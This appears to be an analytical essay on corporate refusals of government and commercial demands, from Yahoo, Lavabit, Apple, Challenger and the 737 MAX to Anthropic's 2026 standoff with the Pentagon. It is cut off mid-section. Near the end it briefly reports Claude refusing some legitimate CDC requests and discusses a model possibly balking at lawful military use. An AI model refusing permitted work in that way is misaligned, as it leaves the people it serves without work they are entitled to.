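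Losing may also have discouraged Yahoo from trying again. In 2016, journalists reported that Yahoo, under a different chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had obeyed a secret order in 2015 to search its users' incoming email. According to their sources, executives chose not to fight the order partly because they expected to lose. Yahoo called the report misleading.

### Google and mainland China

Google opened a Chinese search engine in 2006 and removed results that the government banned, as Chinese rules required for operating there. In January 2010 the company disclosed an attack on its systems, which it said came from China and was partly aimed at reading the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It announced that it would stop censoring results, and in March it redirected mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

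Google had accepted censorship in China for four years before it refused, although it had said in 2006 that it would reconsider if conditions turned out badly. The Chinese government could withdraw Google's operating licence or block its sites, and Google had no realistic prospect of overturning either in a Chinese court. By refusing, Google gave up roughly a third of the search market in the country with the most internet users. Most of the loss was in future business, since analysts attributed only a percent or two of Google's revenue to China at the time. Its founders could make that choice because they controlled most of the votes, and one of them, Sergey Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, pushed for it.

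People in mainland China gained little. The state's own filters blocked banned results from the Hong Kong site, and many users moved to Baidu, a domestic rival that censored its results.

In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google had been developing Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. No official had forced the company to return. By then China had about twice as many internet users as in 2010, and Sundar Pichai had taken over the day-to-day running of Google from its founders. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, a few months after staff opposition led Google to decide not to renew its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Pichai told Congress in December that Google had no plans to launch a search engine in China, and another executive told senators in 2019 that the project was over. Google had come closer to abandoning its limit for commercial reasons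 than it had under pressure from the Chinese government.

### Lavabit

Levison owned and ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users. In June 2013, the FBI obtained a court order for data about one user's communications. The user later turned out to be Snowden. Because of the encryption, the FBI then demanded the service's private keys, which would have let it read everyone's traffic. Levison offered to collect the single user's data himself, but prosecutors considered this inadequate, and a judge ordered him to surrender the keys.

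Levison handed over the keys as a printout in type so small that prosecutors called it illegible. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until the FBI received a usable copy. He gave up the keys after two days and closed the service on 8 August. A secrecy order prevented him from telling his users why.

Levison owned the company, so nobody could dismiss him, but he had no legal department, and that hurt his appeal. The appeal court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 without deciding whether the government may demand a company's keys, because he hadn't properly raised his main arguments before the trial judge. He failed to keep the keys from the FBI, but he made them useless for monitoring future messages by closing the company. He lost his business, and his users lost their accounts. The chief executive of a listed company probably couldn't persuade a board to do the same.

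### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used, but couldn't get past its passcode. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the phone's protections against repeated guessing. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

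Cook refused in a public letter. He argued that the software could unlock other phones if it leaked, and that a court able to order this could order companies to build other surveillance tools. The government also had a strong case. It had a warrant, the county government that employed the attacker and owned the phone had consented to the search, and the request covered a single device used by a dead mass murderer.

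Public opinion didn't protect Apple. In a Pew Research Center poll that month, 51% of Americans said the company should unlock the phone and 38% said it shouldn't. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott. But Apple had more than $200 billion in cash and securities, Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies supported it in court, and no fine accumulated while the judge considered its objections. Apple also used privacy to sell its products. Similarly, Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* argues that Anthropic, which refused in 2026, depends on being the "safe" alternative for its value. In both cases, refusing fit the company's principles and its business interests, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

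The day before the hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and dropped the case. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge had already refused to order Apple to help, but his ruling didn't bind other courts. Apple never gave in, but the FBI used a hacking firm as a substitute and got into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the order was lawful.

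### The law firms

In March and April 2025, President Trump signed executive orders against five large US law firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. He objected to clients they had represented and lawyers they had employed, including some who had investigated him. The orders sought to suspend lawyers' security clearances and keep staff out of federal buildings, and they threatened the firms' clients' government contracts. WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders* reported that several firms told judges the orders would effectively bankrupt them.

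Four of the five law firms that Trump targeted with orders sued. The fifth, Paul Weiss, negotiated, and Trump withdrew the order against it in return for $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Battle With Big Law Firms Heads Into 2026* (2026) reports that eight other firms then made deals to avoid orders of their own, bringing the total to nine settlements and nearly $1 billion in promised work.

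The law firms that fought and those that settled already had different businesses. A lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *A year after Trump's law firm orders* said the firms that fought specialised in litigation, while those that settled depended more on regulators' approval for their clients' deals. The distinction isn't perfect, because Polantz (2026), in *Trump administration drops suits against law firms with ties to Democrats*, notes that the four suing firms had also traded on their access to government and had to recast themselves as its adversaries. Still, these differences mean that comparing the two groups isn't a clean test of courage.

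In May and June 2025, four different judges ruled that Trump's orders against the law firms that sued were unconstitutional. The orders made these decisions easier by openly stating why Trump had chosen each firm, so the judges didn't have to infer a retaliatory motive (Strom, 2026, *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*). A government that gave a neutral reason would be harder to beat in court.

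The firms' victory wasn't final. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals, and Susman Godfrey declared "we won" (CBS News, *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*). Less than 24 hours later, the department reversed that decision. At the appeal hearing in May, its lawyer argued that earlier rulings give the president authority over security clearances (Associated Press, *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them*, 2026), but the judges seemed sceptical of the government's case (Reuters, *US appeals court questions Trump’s push to punish major law firms*, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, was still discussing what the administration might do if the judges split (Simson, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, 2026).

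The government also kept up some pressure by other means. The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, hired Susman Godfrey for its suit over the orders, and the Justice Department tried to have the firm disqualified. A judge refused in October (Keckley, 2026, *Court Denies Gov't Bid To DQ Susman Godfrey In ABA's Suit*).

The law firms that settled with Trump avoided his executive orders, but their deals were unwritten and gave little protection against further demands, according to *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over* (Best Law Firms). *Big Law Boss's Secret Trump Courtship Ends in Humiliation* (The Daily Beast) reports that when Trump announced Paul Weiss's deal, he added a ban on diversity policies and an admission of wrongdoing that the firm's chairman, Brad Karp, privately called false. In July 2026 the settling firms were dealing with Justice Department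 subpoenas, according to *Firms That Struck EO Deals Subpoenaed Over ABA Suit* (Boysen, Knezevich et al., 2026).

More than 260 lawyers left Paul Weiss in the year after its deal, 70% more than in the year before, and its hiring fell by about a quarter. Karp stepped down as chairman in February 2026, but this followed the emergence of details about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so his departure is weak evidence of the consequences of settling.

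The free work may cost less than the headlines suggested. In November 2026, CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* reported that Kirkland & Ellis had delivered nearly $12 million so far, about a tenth of the $125 million it had promised.

The civil rights lawyer John Relman argued in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing* (2026) that fighting was wiser, noting that all four firms that sued increased their profits per partner in 2025. But many of the firms that settled did too. LawFuel's *Exclusive Coverage · 2026 Am Law 100* lists the ten most profitable US firms, five of which had settled. Profits per equity partner rose by 20% at Kirkland, 21% at Latham & Watkins, 14% at Paul Weiss and 12% at both Simpson Thacher and Milbank.

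The other five firms on the list neither sued nor settled, and their profits per partner rose by an average of 24%, against 16% for the firms that settled. This is weak evidence that settling hurt, because the sample is small and the firms differ in many ways. It was a good year for large law firms, and none of these figures show that suing or settling was ruinous. The firms that sued couldn't have known this when they had to decide.

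As of March 2026, Trump had not issued an order against another law firm since the judges ruled, which also helped the firms that had stayed quiet and taken no risk. Relman thinks the profession could have stopped the campaign early if the large firms had supported one another.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Means of pressure | Cost | What protected the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
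| Qwest, 2001 | NSA contracts | Lost business, but disputed | Little | Limit kept; rivals complied |
| Telephone companies, after 2001 | Official request and written assurance | About 40 lawsuits | Immunity law of 2008 | No limit set; suits dismissed |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Secret orders and a threatened fine | Legal costs; fine avoided by complying | Secrecy | Limit lost |
| Google, 2010 | Licence and blocking | Most of its Chinese search business | Founders' votes; small share of revenue | Limit kept; return considered, then dropped |
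| Lavabit, 2013 | Court order and daily fine | The whole business | Sole ownership | Keys surrendered; service closed |
| Apple, 2016 | Court order | Legal costs and criticism | Cash, allies, a public hearing | Limit kept; no ruling on the order |
| Four law firms, 2025 | Executive orders | Legal costs; risk of losing clients | Quick court protection | Orders blocked; appeal pending |
| Nine law firms, 2025 | Executive order or fear of one | Free work, departures, reputation | Private deals | Orders avoided; new demands |

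Companies did best when a court stopped the penalty from growing while judges considered the case. Apple and the four law firms had that protection. Yahoo and Lavabit could also argue their cases before judges, but they faced fines that would have grown each day they waited. Google had no useful court in China and could refuse only because it could leave.

Money matters mainly because it lets a company refuse for longer. A fine of $5,000 a day was enough to make Levison comply, but it would have been trivial for Apple. The government designed Yahoo's fine to outgrow any company's reserves, however, so wealth doesn't protect a company if the state can set the penalty as high as it likes.

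Public opinion seems to have mattered less than support from customers, staff and other companies that could file briefs or take their business elsewhere. Most Americans disagreed with Apple. Companies can get that support only when a dispute is public, and Yahoo's and Lavabit's disputes were not.

A supplier that is hard to replace can bargain over a contract, but the state also has a stronger reason to compel it. The FBI pressed Apple because only Apple could write the software, and it gave up the case once it found another way into the phone. It pressed Levison because only he had the keys.

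### The refusals nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how often refusals succeed, because most refusals that failed early or stayed secret never reach the public record. Suppose 100 companies refuse a secret demand. Eighty give in within weeks. Ten hold out until the agency quietly drops the matter. The last ten reach a public court, and seven of them win. An outsider sees seven successes in ten attempts, but 17 of the 100 companies succeeded.

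Only a handful of people or companies that received national security letters are known to have gone to court over them. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records without a judge's approval, usually with an order not to discuss them. The Justice Department's inspector general counted about 143,000 requests in such letters from 2003 to 2005. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, challenged his letter in 2004. The FBI withdrew its demand for the records two years later, but he couldn't publicly identify himself as the recipient until 2010.

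The same bias affects any list of what successful refusals have in common. A company with good lawyers, plenty of money and public allies is more likely to win, but it is also more likely to get press coverage whether it wins or loses. Some of the traits on such a list may therefore have drawn attention to the refusals without helping them succeed.

Other companies give in before anyone makes a demand. Strom reports that many large law firms have avoided free work for immigrants since the executive orders, including the kinds of cases they took during Trump's first term. A firm that dropped such clients to avoid attention would not be counted among the four that sued or the nine that settled.

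## What happened to earlier executives who put safety or ethics before profit?

Governments usually have to ask for what they want, but commercial pressure seldom comes as an ultimatum. It often influences small technical decisions, so it is hard to identify a moment when someone could have refused.

Two well-documented failures to put safety first ended in disaster. The night before the Challenger launch in 1986, managers at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol overruled their engineers' advice to delay it, and Boeing let cost and schedule influence safety decisions on its 737 MAX. Johnson & Johnson in 1982 and the pharmacy chain CVS in 2014 gave up sales to protect people's health, and both prospered. The board of Danone, a French food company, removed its socially minded chief executive in 2021.

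### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket motors for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between a motor's segments, and NASA had classed them since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it six times in a row.

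Thiokol badly needed NASA's business. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* put it at $300 million to $400 million a year. Thiokol was the only supplier of the motors, but rivals wanted a share of the work, and it was negotiating its next production contract when the forecast for the launch on 28 January 1986 fell to about 26°F (−3°C). Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident allows a close reconstruction of the day before, in Eastern time:

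1. At about 2:30 p.m., Thiokol's engineers in Utah met to discuss the forecast. Cold rubber is stiffer, so they feared the O-rings would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas.
2. At 5:45 p.m., they raised this by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the contract. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood them to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions.
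3. At 8:45 p.m., a larger teleconference began. The engineer Roger Boisjoly described soot that had blown past the seals on the coldest flight so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Someone objected that soot had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't put a number on the risk. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.
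4. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.
5. At about 10:30 p.m., Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision.
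6. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer." Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. A Thiokol official told reporters that he could argue both ways about the contract talks, because the company would keep the work as long as shuttles flew. The testimony shows clearly that NASA objected and Thiokol gave way, but not how much each manager was thinking about money.

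### Who has to prove what

Before a normal launch, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his vote, said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

The switch mattered because the same evidence could lead to opposite decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineers' data that night were consistent with any chance of failure between 2% and 40%. The shuttle would stay on the ground under a rule that allows a launch only if the risk is demonstrably below 1%, but it would fly under a rule that stops a launch only if the risk is demonstrably above 50%. An AI company deciding whether to pause after an ambiguous test result also has to choose which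 of these rules to apply.

Mulloy's objection to Thiokol's proposed temperature limit was reasonable. NASA's launch rules contained no such limit for the joints, the shuttle had flown 24 times under those rules, and Thiokol was proposing the change on the eve of a launch. He pointed out that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle grounded until April. The figure was also the lowest temperature the engineers had experience with, and they hadn't measured a temperature at which the seals failed.

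By the definition used here, Thiokol therefore had no line to hold, because nobody had stated the limit in advance. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, tried to appeal to an older limit, since he understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this figure referred to the propellant's temperature. An unambiguous limit for the joints would have forced NASA to ask for an exception, though NASA might have granted it, given how often Mulloy had waived the O-ring constraint.

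### A decision that nobody owned

Hardy wouldn't overrule the contractor, and the contractor's managers were trying to satisfy Hardy and Mulloy, so each side could treat the decision to launch as the other's.

NASA's chain of command spread the responsibility further. Reinartz admitted deciding not to tell Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that evening about the weather facing the recovery ships, but didn't mention the seals because he thought managers at his own level had settled the matter. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned that Thiokol had raised a concern and withdrawn it. He saw the signed recommendation and told nobody, since he wasn't in the reporting line for launches. Boisjoly accepted that managers were entitled to decide once they had heard the engineers.

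The launch director, Gene Thomas, had the clearest authority to refuse, but he did not know about the 53°F recommendation. He testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had.

The warning came from subordinates who had little protection. Mason, who told Lund to think as a manager rather than an engineer, was his superior. NASA couldn't dismiss either of them, but it could give its business to another company. When NASA later considered suing Thiokol, officials recognised that the company might claim NASA had used economic duress to get the recommendation to launch, according to *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

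### How cost and schedule reached the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An 18-month inquiry by the House transportation committee named production pressures among the main causes, along with faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

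Boeing came under pressure in 2010, when Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its rival to the 737. Boeing responded by fitting new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new plane. Airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to the new version without simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training.

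The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more scrutiny and training. Boeing then persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A sales promise affected what pilots knew about their aircraft without any executive needing to order anyone to put profit before safety.

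At Boeing, too, warnings came from employees below the top executives. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who knew about the test were authorised to act for the FAA, but they didn't report it to the agency. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued. Investigators didn't attribute either crash to those mistakes, so his warning is better evidence of how Boeing treated its schedule than of why the planes crashed.

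After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the burden of proof again fell on those who wanted the planes grounded. An FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the planes kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. Two days after the second crash, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding them. Regulators in many other countries had already grounded them without waiting for proof, and the United States did the same a day later.

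Boeing's board could dismiss its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, at any time, and did so in December 2019, nine months after the second 737 MAX crash. An executive who had insisted on costly pilot training in 2015 would have faced the same board, without any crashes to justify the expense.

### When caution pays the company

Boeing would almost certainly have made more money by being careful. A company that cares only about profit should pay for a precaution when

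C < Δp × L

where C is its cost, Δp is the reduction in the chance of an accident, and L is what an accident would cost the company. Boeing put its losses from the crashes and the grounding at about $20 billion. The discount on the first 150 planes that Southwest ordered would have cost $150 million. Simulator training would have been worth that much if it cut the chance of the disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. If other airlines had demanded similar concessions and the bill had been ten times larger, the threshold would still have been only 7.5 points.

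Thiokol's case is less reassuring, because the company remained NASA's supplier after the Challenger disaster. According to GAO, Thiokol accepted a $10 million cut in its fee on condition that NASA didn't formally hold it liable, and did about $505 million of redesign and recovery work without profit. Its maximum fee still rose from $84.4 million to $86 million because the restructured contract was much larger, but fell from about 14% of estimated costs to 6%. The Los Angeles Times' *Challenger Settlements Disclosed* reported that Thiokol also paid $4.6 million towards settlements with four of the astronauts' families.

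NASA had considered making Thiokol replace the lost shuttle, but wanted to avoid a long court case that might have damaged the space programme. So being hard to replace protected Thiokol after the accident, although it hadn't given its managers the confidence to disappoint NASA beforehand. The company's loss was small compared with seven deaths and a destroyed spacecraft. Self-interest makes a company careful only as much as it expects to pay for the harm, and an AI company may not have to pay for harm that a customer does with its model.

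### Two choices that paid

Between 29 September and 1 October 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. The poisoner had apparently tampered with the bottles in shops, so Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, could have argued that it wasn't to blame. Under chief executive James Burke, the company recalled 31 million bottles at a cost of $100 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Tylenol and the Legacy of J&J's James Burke*.

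Tylenol's share of the $1.2 billion-a-year US painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%, equivalent to annual sales falling from about $420 million to $84 million. The recall itself caused some of the drop by emptying the shelves. On 11 November the company presented new tamper-resistant packaging. Tylenol regained its old share and then exceeded it.

Burke's choice was probably the profitable one even at the time. Few people would have kept buying capsules that might contain cyanide, so refusing to recall them would have saved little. In *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co.* (1986), Johnson & Johnson tried to make its insurers pay for the recall. Judge Barry rejected the claim because the company had decided that recall insurance was too expensive and had let it lapse. She called the recall "a major business coup." The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted her view that the company wanted to prevent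 deaths and calm the public and, "less altruistically," to restore Tylenol's position.

The board could have dismissed Burke, but he didn't need to persuade it that the danger was real, because seven people had died and the news came from outside the company. Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982) opens with a newspaper reporter's call to the company. Johnson & Johnson also withdrew capsules before anyone knew how the cyanide had got in, which put the burden on proving the product safe, as Thiokol's engineers had wanted for the shuttle launch. The new packaging didn't prevent another poisoned capsule from killing a woman in New York State in 1986, and the company then stopped selling the capsules altogether.

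CVS had more time to decide than Johnson & Johnson did before its recall. In February 2014 CVS's chief executive, Larry Merlo, announced that the company's 7,600 pharmacies would stop selling tobacco by October. BenefitsPRO's *CVS snuffs out tobacco sales* (2014) reported that CVS expected to lose about $2 billion in annual revenue, or 17 cents a share. That was only 1.6% of its revenue of about $125 billion. Johnson & Johnson's recall had cost a similar share, just under 2% of annual sales.

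Merlo also had a commercial reason. CVS wanted more business from doctors, hospitals and other care providers, and its chief medical officer said dropping tobacco would give it a "competitive advantage" with physicians, according to PBS. The company left its profit forecast for 2014 and its five-year projections unchanged. Its revenue rose to about $153 billion in 2015, but most of the growth came from managing prescription-drug plans, so it is hard to say whether ending tobacco sales paid for itself.

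Doctors had warned about smoking for decades, so Merlo didn't need an engineer to alert him to the danger. The decision came from the top, and the business plan made it easy to support for the directors, who could have removed him. CVS had sold cigarettes for years, so it was setting a new limit rather than defending an existing one under threat. Smokers could still buy tobacco at Walgreen, the largest American pharmacy chain, as Felberbaum (2014) noted in *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales*.

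### Danone and the cost of poor results

Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, seemed to have stronger backing than either of them. In June 2020, more than 99% of the votes at Danone's shareholder meeting favoured making it the first listed *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status that writes social and environmental goals into a company's articles. Faber said the shareholders had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman," the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. He lost both positions nine months later.

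Danone's shares had lost 27% in 2020, as the pandemic closed restaurants that bought its bottled water. The shares had also done poorly before the pandemic. Cantale (2021) calculated that they had gained only 3% under Faber, while Nestlé's rose by more than 45% and Unilever's by 70%. Bluebell Capital, an activist fund that buys stakes to press for changes, wrote to a director in November asking for a new chief executive. In February 2021 a group of shareholders published a letter complaining of weak sales growth and margins, according to FoodNavigator's *Shareholders go public with letter calling for changes at Danone* (2021).

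In early March, Faber offered to step down as chief executive but stay on as chairman. His critics replied that this would constrain his successor. Two weeks later, the board removed him from both posts.

Bluebell and its main ally, Artisan Partners, together owned less than 6% of Danone, according to The Conversation's *Danone's CEO has been ousted for being progressive*. They needed the directors to dismiss Faber, the CEO, and RTÉ reported that the directors were already divided over his reorganisation of the business. Danone's mission gave him no right to his job. Similarly, Unilever's promise of an independent board for Ben & Jerry's didn't prevent years of conflict over the ice-cream maker's activism.

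Faber's critics objected mostly to Danone's results, so his departure doesn't clearly show that investors punished him for his ethics. Bluebell did complain that he had failed to balance sustainability with returns to shareholders, and Artisan hadn't supported the new legal status, but nobody had demanded that Danone abandon a particular social commitment. In announcing his departure, Danone (2021) praised his vision and reaffirmed its "purpose-driven" model. The company still had the legal status years later, and in 2026 it raised its dividend by 4.7% under the chairman who had replaced him. Keeping the status doesn't show how much profit the new management was willing to give up for the mission.

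Poor results seem to have reduced Faber's freedom. They gave investors a reason to suspect that every social project was a distraction, and gave directors who disliked him for other reasons a respectable argument for removing him. Burke and Merlo could present their decisions as good for business, and nobody could hold years of disappointing returns against them. Thiokol may have been constrained in a similar way as a supplier. Boisjoly later wrote that it was negotiating a lower price to protect its position as sole supplier, which may have made it harder to tell the customer to wait.

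### What five chosen cases cannot prove

If Lund had refused to change his vote, NASA would have waited for warmer weather, Challenger would probably have landed safely, and no commission would have taken testimony about the teleconference. His company might have remembered him as the man who annoyed its biggest customer over a seal that had never caused an accident. Inquiries follow disasters, so they record warnings that managers wrongly ignored and miss most of those they heeded. They also miss warnings that were ignored without harm, so nobody can work out from Challenger and the 737 MAX how often an alarmed engineer is right.

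The Tylenol case has the opposite bias. Business schools teach it because the brand recovered. A company that recalled its only product and went bankrupt would be taught less often, even if its chief executive had behaved better than Burke. One good decision is also weak evidence of how a company behaves in general. Johnson & Johnson later faced tens of thousands of lawsuits alleging that its talcum powder contained asbestos and caused cancer, which the company denies.

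Whether ethics paid off financially also depends on when the results are measured. Tylenol looked like a disaster in October 1982 and a triumph a year or two later. The 737 MAX looked like a commercial success until the first crash.

No executive in the five cases kept to a limit stated in advance, against a direct demand, at a large and lasting cost to the company. Burke and Merlo had good commercial reasons for what they did, and Faber lost his job in a dispute mainly about performance. Lund came closest to facing such a demand, and he gave way within about half an hour.

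## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Unlike Lund, Dario Amodei had about five months to consider the demand from his customer, the Pentagon. He publicly refused it on 26 February 2026. The government then tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors. By late November, one court had struck down most of those measures, another had upheld the rest, and the military had stopped using Anthropic's products.

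In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her account draws on the emails between the two sides, so it is a better guide than either side's public statements.

### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that Anthropic supplied through partner companies. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

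Anthropic's usage policy for the military had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human involvement.

These two limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It couldn't read the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model that the military had already installed. If an officer had violated either limit, Anthropic might never have found out.

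### From a request to an ultimatum

Anthropic later told an appeals court that the Pentagon made its demand in September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The two sides were then discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

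From December, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. In Lin's account, these emails were consistently respectful.

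On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the department wasn't singling Anthropic out at this stage. But relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Amodei had criticised the administration's AI policies, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. In January, Amodei also published an essay that called for a hard line against the abuse of AI by democracies.

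Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

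Lin later treated the second threat as evidence against the first, since a government doesn't usually try to force a company to work for it if it fears the company will sabotage it. An official could consistently make both threats if he believed that Claude was indispensable without the restrictions and dangerous with them. But Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about the model being unsafe or open to tampering.

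Amodei replied two days later that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The government's response

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for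 its payroll.

Agencies complied quickly. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration ordered Anthropic to stop work.

Hegseth made his formal determinations on 3 March. Lin found that they relied on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. The department therefore wrote down its reasons after the president and the secretary had announced the punishment. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

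### The Pentagon's case

Commanders need to know what their equipment will do. Suppose small armed boats attack a warship, too many and too fast for its officers to approve each shot. The captain switches the defences to automatic, which is lawful. If Claude runs part of those defences and its developer has trained it to avoid autonomous killing, nobody on board can be sure the guns will fire.

Michael had some evidence that this could be a problem. He testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. The captain in the example would have no time to call. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department that he did not object to that use. Michael thought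 the contract plainly allowed it, so he took the executive's question as a warning that Anthropic might second-guess other operations.

Claude had also refused government requests before, turning down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in 2025. The CDC was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that restrictions meant for the public can get in the way of legitimate government work, but it doesn't suggest bad faith.

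The department also considered the limits unnecessary. Its spokesman, Parnell, denied that it wanted either use. WFMD, a radio station, quoted him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If so, "all lawful uses" already excluded it. Critics might ask why the department refused terms that banned only uses it did not want. One answer is that its plans could change in a war, and the supplier would then have a say in what the terms meant.

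Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, put the argument well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier staying in the military's systems while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy AI from another company, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. They also partly support a rule for contractors, because Claude reached the military through other companies' software, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract wouldn't have removed it. But these reasons don't justify banning contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, or ordering the Treasury to stop using it.

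### Two statutes and two courts

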